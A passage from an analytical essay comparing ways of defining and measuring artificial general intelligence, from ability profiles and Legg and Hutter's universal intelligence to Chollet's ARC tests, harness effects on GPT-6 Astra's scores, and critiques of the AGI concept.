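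His figure for GPT-5 differs from the 22 in the table for two reasons. He starts from a mean of 58, one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues give, and he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from collapsing. He reports a geometric mean of 16 as a result, but that number has no real meaning because it depends heavily on the replacement. With GPT-5's profile, replacing the zero with one point gives a geometric mean of 39, while a millionth of a point gives about 10. The coherence score is less sensitive to the replacement.

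Fourati says that under the arithmetic mean a system could look general while failing completely at reasoning or memory. This is a fair complaint about partial scores, since a system with nine perfect abilities and no memory would score 90%. But it doesn't affect the definition of AGI. No ability can score above 100%, so a total of 100% requires a perfect score in all ten, and all of these means then give the same result.

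No single value of *p* can be right for every purpose, because how much a weakness limits a system depends on the task. Running a project for several months requires long-term storage, but translating a page doesn't. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new lasting memories and still reason and converse well, so a geometric mean of 0 would be an odd summary of that person's intelligence.

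Fourati offers some outside support for his measure. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than the 57 to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of it scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because his measure and the puzzles test different things on different scales. There is no reason to expect their scores to agree, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have favoured a different formula.

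### Profiles measured against people

A second group at Google DeepMind, again including Morris and Shane Legg, proposed a way of testing that gives no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

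In the evaluation, researchers first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions and an independent audit so that the model cannot have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they plot the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. The human sample is the main advance over the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Burnell and colleagues cite among earlier efforts that lack a solid comparison with people.

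So far this is a plan for a test. Its three accompanying profiles are hypothetical, and existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues say they are working with academic researchers on private tests to fill these gaps.

They describe a system above the human median in all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, only one person in eleven would meet it. A machine could therefore fail to meet the standard and still be more evenly able than most people. If an individual human is the fair standard, as Chen and colleagues hold, the minimum for each faculty should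 be well below the median.

Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, which raises a similar problem. A blind historian would lose nearly all the points for visual processing, though nobody would say she lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

A profile shows unevenness that a total hides. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and argues that, because capabilities will not arrive together, there is no clear point at which anyone has achieved AGI. It recommends that governments monitor specific dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A profile of human faculties does little to help with this, because none of the ten faculties is virology, and a system could become dangerous in that field while remaining below the median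 in attention or social cognition.

### Do human abilities divide machines correctly?

Factor analysis identifies how people differ from one another. It reveals little about abilities that almost everyone has, because a test that everyone passes produces no differences to analyse. Machines often lack those abilities. The analysis also gives no reason to expect that two skills that are correlated in people will be correlated in a system with a different design and training.

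The detailed scores suggest that abilities that go together in people often don't in AI models. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic but none for geometry or calculus. Within hearing, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhyme, rhythm or musical judgment. Within reasoning, it got full marks for deduction and planning but none for adapting to an unstated rule. Two models are far too few for a factor analysis, and studies of benchmark scores across many models have found signs of a single factor behind much of the variation. Still, a tester could safely assume that a person who transcribed a lecture perfectly could also tell whether two words rhyme, and that assumption would have been wrong for GPT-5.

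This matters less if the list serves only as a checklist. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can do what people can do should test it for those abilities, however it works inside. Burnell and colleagues defend their list as a practical starting point. They expect that some human faculties will turn out to be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have others that people lack, such as reading text directly as tokens without seeing it. The checklist can't rely on a few items to stand in for a whole ability, as tests of people do, so each narrow skill needs its own test. Morris and colleagues had already warned that tests from psychology may not measure in a computer what they measure in a person.

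The way abilities are divided also affects the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two abilities, while Burnell and colleagues put both under memory. Merging them in GPT-5's profile gives the combined ability a score of 20 and raises the arithmetic mean from 57 to 61 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54, with no change in the model. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the total, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both groups started from research on human cognition and arrived at different lists, so there is no single correct way to divide even human abilities that follows from that research. Anyone using a strict rule about weaknesses therefore has to justify the categories better than someone using a simple average.

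### Do notes count as memory?

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is the most damaging score in its profile, but it may depend on what the system is allowed to use. With good notes from earlier sessions, an agent in 2026 could recall yesterday's address or summarize last week's film, the kinds of task Hendrycks and colleagues set. Their emphasis on isolating each ability suggests they would be reluctant to accept recall from notes.

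Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how a product works, that its parts may be hard to separate, and that the model alone would not behave like the product people use. They also say that a memory test should measure how well a system keeps track of information by any mechanism, which would include taking notes.

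They acknowledge that letting a system use tools can distort a test. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, the test measures its skill at searching rather than its memory. It would also be strange to conclude that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Their minimum safeguard is to give the people in the comparison the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but a memory test in which everyone has a notebook still largely measures how well they keep notes.

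A reasonable compromise is to separate what the system recorded for itself from what it looked up. An agent's notes from its own experience serve as memory because they let it use what it learned in later tasks, whereas a search engine supplies what other people learned. The agent must still decide what to write down and find the right note when it needs it, and a test can measure how well it does both.

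Suppose notes earned GPT-5 full marks for recalling stories and events and for recalling exact wording, which together are worth six of the ten points for storage, but none of the other four points. If nothing else changed, its total would rise from 57% to 63%, and its geometric mean from 0 to 58. The other four points are for linking things together, which includes carrying out a procedure on cue and applying a user's preferences without a reminder. Notes could help with some of that too, but they help less with the skills that Burnell and colleagues call procedural, which people acquire by practice and which psychologists can separate from memory for facts.

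## The view that general AI means learning new things efficiently

A test built from human abilities measures what a system can do when tested, but shows much less about how the system got its skills or how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Some researchers think "general" should mean the ability to handle such unfamiliar tasks, so that a system can know a great deal and still be narrow. They have produced both a definition of intelligence that covers every possible machine and the puzzle tests on which Astra got the two very different scores that Business Standard reported.

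### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and other experts. They condensed these into a single idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

Here *π* is the agent and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence. An environment *μ* receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*, which by definition never exceeds 1. *E* contains every such environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that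 takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose these particular weights to reward the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but we consider 10 the intelligent answer because its rule is simpler.

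The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is just one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation, because that program learns a little in almost every environment.

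Nobody can compute an exact score, because finding *K* for an environment would require ruling out every shorter program that might describe it. Some of those programs never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) approximate the score by generating environment programs at random, bit by bit, so that short ones turn up more often, and averaging an agent's reward over the sample.

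The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. But even 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, so two languages could rank the same agents differently. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, because even if simple hypotheses deserve more belief, someone might care most about how an agent does in a complicated environment such as a hospital.

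### Skill that developers can buy

The formula places no limits on how an agent works inside, so a builder could store good strategies for many simple environments, and the agent would score well while learning almost nothing. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed his own definition to address this problem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any task they know in advance, either by writing knowledge into it or by giving it unlimited training data.

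His simplest example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a suitable action. In a new situation, it takes the action stored with the most similar one. Because a game can generate endless situations to store, the program can eventually master any video game, but it never gets better at handling anything unlike what it has stored. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

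People have to learn chess before they can play it well, so a person's skill at chess is good evidence of a wider ability to learn. Chollet says this inference fails for machines, because a machine's skill may come from its engineers' intelligence. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Leaving out the technical details, the contribution of each task is

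(skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty measures how far the test departs from what the system practised. If the test only repeats the practice, the difficulty is zero and even a perfect result earns no credit. Suppose two systems begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same new game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 990. The measure divides by the sum of knowledge and practice, which is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first counts as fifty times as intelligent on that task.

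This reverses Chen and colleagues' verdict on the two chess masters, since Chollet would rate the faster learner as more intelligent. He offers his definition mainly as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. A surgeon who learned slowly and now operates brilliantly seems to have something the definition leaves out, though "skill" may be a better word for it than "intelligence".

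Chollet thinks human intelligence is itself specialized, so he proposes testing machines only on tasks that matter to people, and giving people and machines the same starting knowledge. This would be what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry that people seem to be born with.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

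Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grids contain green outlines on a black background. In the second grids, the area inside every closed outline is yellow, while outlines with a gap stay empty. People can see this rule without having studied anything, and because each puzzle has its own rule, remembering the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much.

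ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning or involve several interacting rules. People take about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, up from about 30 in the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and their prize contests.

In the third version, the puzzles became games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are and what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which a new player has to discover by moving around and watching what changes. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has already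 discovered.

The score depends on how many actions the system uses. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system uses *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a small allowance for beating the baseline. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

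| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best language models | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Winning contest entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
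| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The rise was faster than almost anyone expected. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% three months before GPT-5.6 Sol. He thought in July that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra saturated it in September with OpenAI's own context management. ARC Prize doesn't seem to have published a higher score on the standard harness since.

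ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but if the estimate is roughly right, Astra's 62.7% is already above an average person's score. This is especially so because Astra was tested on the private games, which are harder than the public ones.

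ARC Prize also lowered the human baseline after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten players, while the revised paper uses roughly the median player among those who completed the level. The change makes high scores easier to get, but it can't explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

### Two scores for one model

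Astra had the same weights in both tests, and neither harness contained advice about the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which gave the higher score, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier work.

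OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 frames fit, and some levels take a person around 50 moves. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

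ARC Prize then ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no reasoning effort on the adapter than with maximum effort on the standard harness. With the adapter, extra effort made hardly any difference. Without it, extra effort mostly helped, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much from its notes. Oddly, no effort beat low effort on the standard harness, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its working into its visible reply,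 which the harness keeps. If a model set to no effort has no private reasoning to preserve, most of its gain on the adapter must come from better handling of the conversation.

Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are both scores for a model plus software, because a model can't play a game without some harness, and the standard one also stores notes. The standard harness is the fairer way to compare models from different companies, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%.

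Generality depends on whether the software contains knowledge of the task, as some harnesses do. ARC Prize reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around known games. On an unfamiliar game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. By Chollet's reasoning, much of the 97.1% came from the researchers' own intelligence.

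In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a score of 99% with models much weaker than Astra, though ARC Prize has not verified the result and the public games are easier. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened and use it to plan. This is a harder case because the harness, though it contains no answers, gives the model a way to approach a game whose rules it doesn't know, and finding one is a good part of what the test was meant to measure.

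OpenAI's adapter contains nothing of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, responding to the July result, ruled out harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. The adapter also comes closer to the conditions for the human testers, who had no notepad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9% therefore seems the better measure of how well Astra learns a new game.

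ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. This view has some merit, because a person who knew that she would forget her reasoning after every move could learn to leave herself better notes. Astra had the same opportunity but still lost more than a third of the available score. The square in the scoring formula makes it hard to tell how serious this shortfall is. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or from matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. ARC Prize observed that models tend to play efficiently once they understand a game, which suggests that outright failures account for most of the loss.

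### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By ARC Prize's count of actions, Astra has passed the human standard on these games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

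It still doesn't call Astra AGI, arguing that the games' narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It had said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The definition refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, and no set of 55 private games can show that a system meets it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar objection more sharply, warning that a benchmark built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

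Some of the skill may also come from training on puzzles similar to those in the test, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. A developer can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of the test, deliberately or not. While checking Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model used the test's numbering of the colours (green is 3, for example) although the prompt never mentioned it.

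ARC-AGI-3 reduces this risk by making its private games unlike the public ones, but it can't prevent a model from being trained on games of the same general kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. One private test of another company's model is limited evidence about Astra, but Astra's score needs a similar check.

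Prior knowledge is another difficulty. In 2019, Chollet wrote that his test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models have been trained on far more text about mazes, game design and programming than any person could read. Keeping words and familiar symbols out of the games reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because knowing how games usually work helps a player guess what a moving square might be. The adults in the human tests had this kind of knowledge too, but far less of it. The action count compares how much experience of a new game each side needs, but it doesn't measure their prior knowledge, which is the other term in Chollet's denominator.

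A system that uses few actions can still be inefficient in other ways. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. These differences matter to anyone paying for the answers, but it's less clear that a thinker who uses more electricity is less intelligent.

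The games test only a limited form of goal-setting. ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities they test, but its standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to discover what counts as winning, but it doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

### Learning that lasts beyond the task

The largest omission is continual learning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) named memory among the abilities the new games would require, but they require it only within a single game. The designers aimed for games that a person could finish in about 20 minutes. They also tried to make the games different enough that a single short program couldn't solve two of them, so a player would have little reason to remember one game when starting the next. Chollet's formal definition has the same limit. For simplicity, it assumes that a system starts every task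 with a blank state, though he says it could be extended to cover learning over a lifetime.

Human learning accumulates. An accountant who learns one client's habits in January works faster in March, and she will pick up a new client's system sooner because she has seen ten others. To learn this way, a machine would have to retain what it learns during use, apply it to tasks that look different, and learn later things faster as a result, all without losing its older skills. Neural networks have particular trouble retaining older skills because training on new material changes the weights those skills depend on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers can mix old material back into the training, but doing so after every working day is slow and expensive.

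Learning from ordinary use is also harder than learning in training, where a program can score thousands of attempts. An AI office assistant might see a new procedure once and never find out whether it followed the steps correctly. If it learns from everything it sees, it will also learn its users' mistakes. A model whose weights change after release is also no longer exactly the model its developer tested for safety.

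Companies mostly avoid these problems by relying on notes and other records, and Astra's results show how much that approach can achieve. In its notes on the games, Astra invented a compact code for the positions of objects, the rules and its plans. But the context, the text a model can take in at once, is finite, and OpenAI says performance can drop slightly as it fills up. Compaction makes room by discarding detail, and the model has to predict which details it will need.

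An agent that can write programs can also store some of the skills that are hard to put into notes. In a separate test with a more advanced harness, Astra could run its own code. For tu93, it wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then others for combat and the patrols' movement, and it checked their predictions against what happened. An agent can reuse saved programs, so a library of them could serve as a kind of practised skill. This would work best for procedures that can be stated exactly. It is much harder to write down how to recognize that a client is about to cancel or that an attempted proof will fail, and people seem to acquire that sort of judgment through changes in the brain that they can't describe.

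Some research systems do change their weights during use. In test-time training, a system briefly trains on the examples in a puzzle before it answers. This method produced the breakthrough in the 2024 ARC contest, where entries reached 53.5% on the first version of the test. The 2025 winner used it to score 24% on the second version with a fairly small model. So a network can learn something useful from a handful of examples, but these contests don't show whether such learning can build up over hundreds of unrelated tasks without damaging what the network learned earlier.

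The survey cites a proposal by Steinbauer and colleagues that makes continual learning one of six pillars of general intelligence. The survey's own analysis gives more attention to two of the others, building ideas out of reusable parts and learning how to learn. According to the survey, current systems still don't generalize robustly from one ARC version to the next. The big gains of summer 2026 came from stronger models and better handling of context, and none of the ARC results requires a model that keeps learning after release.

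Brockman may be right that it makes little difference whether memory sits in the weights or in notes. Chollet's definition doesn't distinguish between them either, since it measures the skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, however the system stores that skill. Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a long series of tasks that share some rules, comparing its progress with that of a copy that starts fresh each time, and then returning to the first task to see what the agent had kept. If notes and saved programs were enough, the agent's lead over the copy would grow steadily for months. If the lead stopped growing once the notes became too long to use well, that would support the view that AGI needs a model that keeps learning.

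## The view that general AI is the wrong goal or the wrong concept

Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialized, but he still uses the word "general" for a machine that could match it. Other researchers want to drop the word. Some argue that no finite system is general, and some argue that "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks. Others object mainly to the term's effects on research and policy.

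### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution equipped us for what our ancestors needed to survive, such as moving around and making sense of what they saw. This is how they explain Moravec's paradox. Walking is a hard problem and chess is a fairly easy one, but walking feels easier to us because we evolved to do it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. It isn't especially hard to write a program that plays much better than him, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards.

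LeCun had already made this argument on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that people lack the memory to explore the tree of possible chess moves as a computer does. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

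Hassabis has the stronger argument. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human skill at chess is limited, but his ability to learn the game at all is evidence that humans can learn a broad range of things, since evolution didn't prepare them for chess. People with much the same kind of brain have learned surgery and tax law. The example counts against human generality only if a general system must perform nearly as well as possible at everything, and few definitions of AGI require that.

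### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In the version that concerns learning, no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems.

Suppose that a problem is a list of ten yes-or-no answers, and that a learner sees nine of them and must predict the tenth. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists. Whatever the first nine answers are, exactly one list continues with yes and one with no. A learner that looks for patterns is therefore right on 512 lists, and so is one that always answers no. In general, for any two learners *A* and *B*,

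Σ error(*A*, *f*) = Σ error(*B*, *f*), summed over every possible problem *f*,

where the error counts only cases that the learner hasn't already seen.

This sum gives every list the same weight, and nearly all long lists have no pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand could come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the list. The problems people want to solve usually do have patterns. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's, and the words in a sentence depend on each other, so a learner that expects regularities has an advantage. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reasonably concludes that any claim to learn well presupposes tasks with some structure. But this presupposition needn't be narrow, since a preference for simple explanations helps in physics, medicine and grammar.

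The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at most problems people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions as broad as Legg and Hutter's, but it doesn't apply directly to Legg and Hutter's measure because that measure gives simple environments more weight.

Their practical argument is stronger. A system that devotes limited resources to a few tasks should usually beat one that spreads them over many. Training a network on several dissimilar tasks can also make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. DeepMind's AlphaFold became so good at predicting protein structures partly because its designers built it for that task alone. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that separate AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

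However, learning one task can also help with others, as when a language model learns one method of multiplication and uses it in thousands of contexts. A general agent can also use specialists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that an agent with internet access could play superb chess by downloading a chess engine. It could run AlphaFold in the same way. Even if specialists are best at every task, the system that chooses among them may have to be general.

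### General or universal?

Hassabis's main reply, which Elon Musk endorsed, was that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree. He calls a system "general" if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this.

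Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the fraction is tiny, since a typical rule for turning a hundred yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output would need a table of about 10^30 entries, which no brain could store. But hardly anyone wants a machine to learn such rules, and Goldfeder and colleagues limit their own goal to useful tasks.

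Hassabis's definition has the opposite fault of being too broad. It covers any ordinary computer but, as with ENIAC, being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one after limited experience. Most people use "general intelligence" to mean something between the two positions, namely the ability to learn a wide range of worthwhile tasks in a reasonable time.

Hassabis defended the concept without claiming that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that he and LeCun both said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

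### A replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal instead. Such a system could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call the result general and reject human performance as the reference point. Their proposal has the advantage of covering valuable abilities that no checklist of human faculties includes.

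Their definition has the same difficulties they find in others. They reject OpenAI's definition because a tester would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but a tester using their definition would also have to choose tasks on which to measure the speed of learning. The result would depend on whether the tester measured speed in hours, examples or energy. They also leave "useful" undefined and say the choice of meaning hardly affects their argument. But it would greatly affect any test, since a hospital and an advertising company would pick different tasks.

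LeCun applies a similar standard to current models. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he suggests that they aren't intelligent because real intelligence shows when one solves new problems without prior training. Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against his view, unless training on similar games explains them.

### General relative to which tasks?

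Majumdar would allow people to call a system general as long as they say what it is general relative to. He writes AGI as a relation,

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*),

where *A* is the agent, *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* gives the probability of meeting each task, *Π* is the scoring rule and *B* is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The agent must satisfy nine conditions, among them breadth, transfer between tasks, robustness and well-calibrated confidence. The condition for breadth is

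P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*, for a task drawn at random from *μ*.

If *θ* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.05, for example, the agent must score at least 80% on at least 95% of tasks.

On this definition, an agent can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. An agent that works only through a computer might qualify for a mix of office tasks, but not if a quarter of the tasks were plumbing. This seems right, but the formal proof is less convincing, because it compares a mix containing only one task, which the agent does well, with another containing only one task, which it does badly. The same method could show that a chess engine has breadth in a world where chess is the only task. The proof shows that a tester can rig the choice of tasks, but not that sensible choices lead to different verdicts.

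Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's generality. This is true only of an agent already at the limit of *δ*, the share of failures that the definition tolerates, and his own theorem requires a change larger than *δ*. Suppose an agent fails 1% of tasks and may fail 5%. If the tester adds a task that the agent always fails, that task must make up just over 4% of the new mix before the agent stops counting as general.

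He also uses Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs, to argue that no program can correctly decide for every possible agent whether that agent is AGI. He concludes that an AI system can't certify its own generality. But people rarely need an infallible test for every possible agent. They can estimate how often a particular agent succeeds by running it on a random sample of the tasks.

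Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (*On the Measure of a Model*, 2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality in roughly this way and stop trying to measure intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected score on a task drawn from a specified environment. Evaluators who use this definition needn't assume that a single trait explains the model's successes, or that some fixed set of tasks reveals it. The researchers also observe that the models with the best ARC scores aren't always the ones people prefer on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. That is weak evidence against intelligence tests, since users may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

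Like the arithmetic mean of the ten abilities, this average can hide unevenness, so Dhar and colleagues offer a second measure, the reciprocal of the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. If two models have the same overall success, one that solves all the easier tasks and none of the harder ones scores higher on this measure than one whose successes are scattered.

The formula goes wrong when the models differ in ability. If one model solves everything up to difficulty 5 and another everything up to difficulty 10, the stronger model gets only about a third of the weaker one's generality score. Difficulty is also different from variety, since chess problems alone can range from very easy to very hard.

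### Does the term mislead people?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a clear definition of AGI would be a poor basis for decisions. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded once it exploded, and which had immediate effects when used. In May 2025 they predicted that the arrival of AGI would be open to doubt and would not have immediate effects. The announcements of September 2026 support the first prediction, since experts still disagreed about whether anything had happened.

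Narayanan and Kapoor also find a fault in each of the usual kinds of definition. Definitions based on behaviour encourage companies to train for the test, and those based on humanlike understanding rely on something nobody knows how to observe directly. Definitions based on economic impact, such as OpenAI's, depend on the world as much as on the system. For instance, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run experiments on people. We could instead consider how well it would do if we let it, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can simulate real work convincingly enough to find out. This is too pessimistic, because an employer can try a system on a sample of real projects long before AI has spread through the economy.

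Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden impact mainly because electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Companies had to invent products, train staff and reorganize their work, and they will have to do the same with AI. *AI as Normal Technology* develops this argument into a wider outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about one case, in which AI systems improve their successors without limit, and they want early warning of it. They add that a system could be AGI without being near that point, or near that point without being AGI. So they accept that some thresholds matter, provided each concerns a particular capability.

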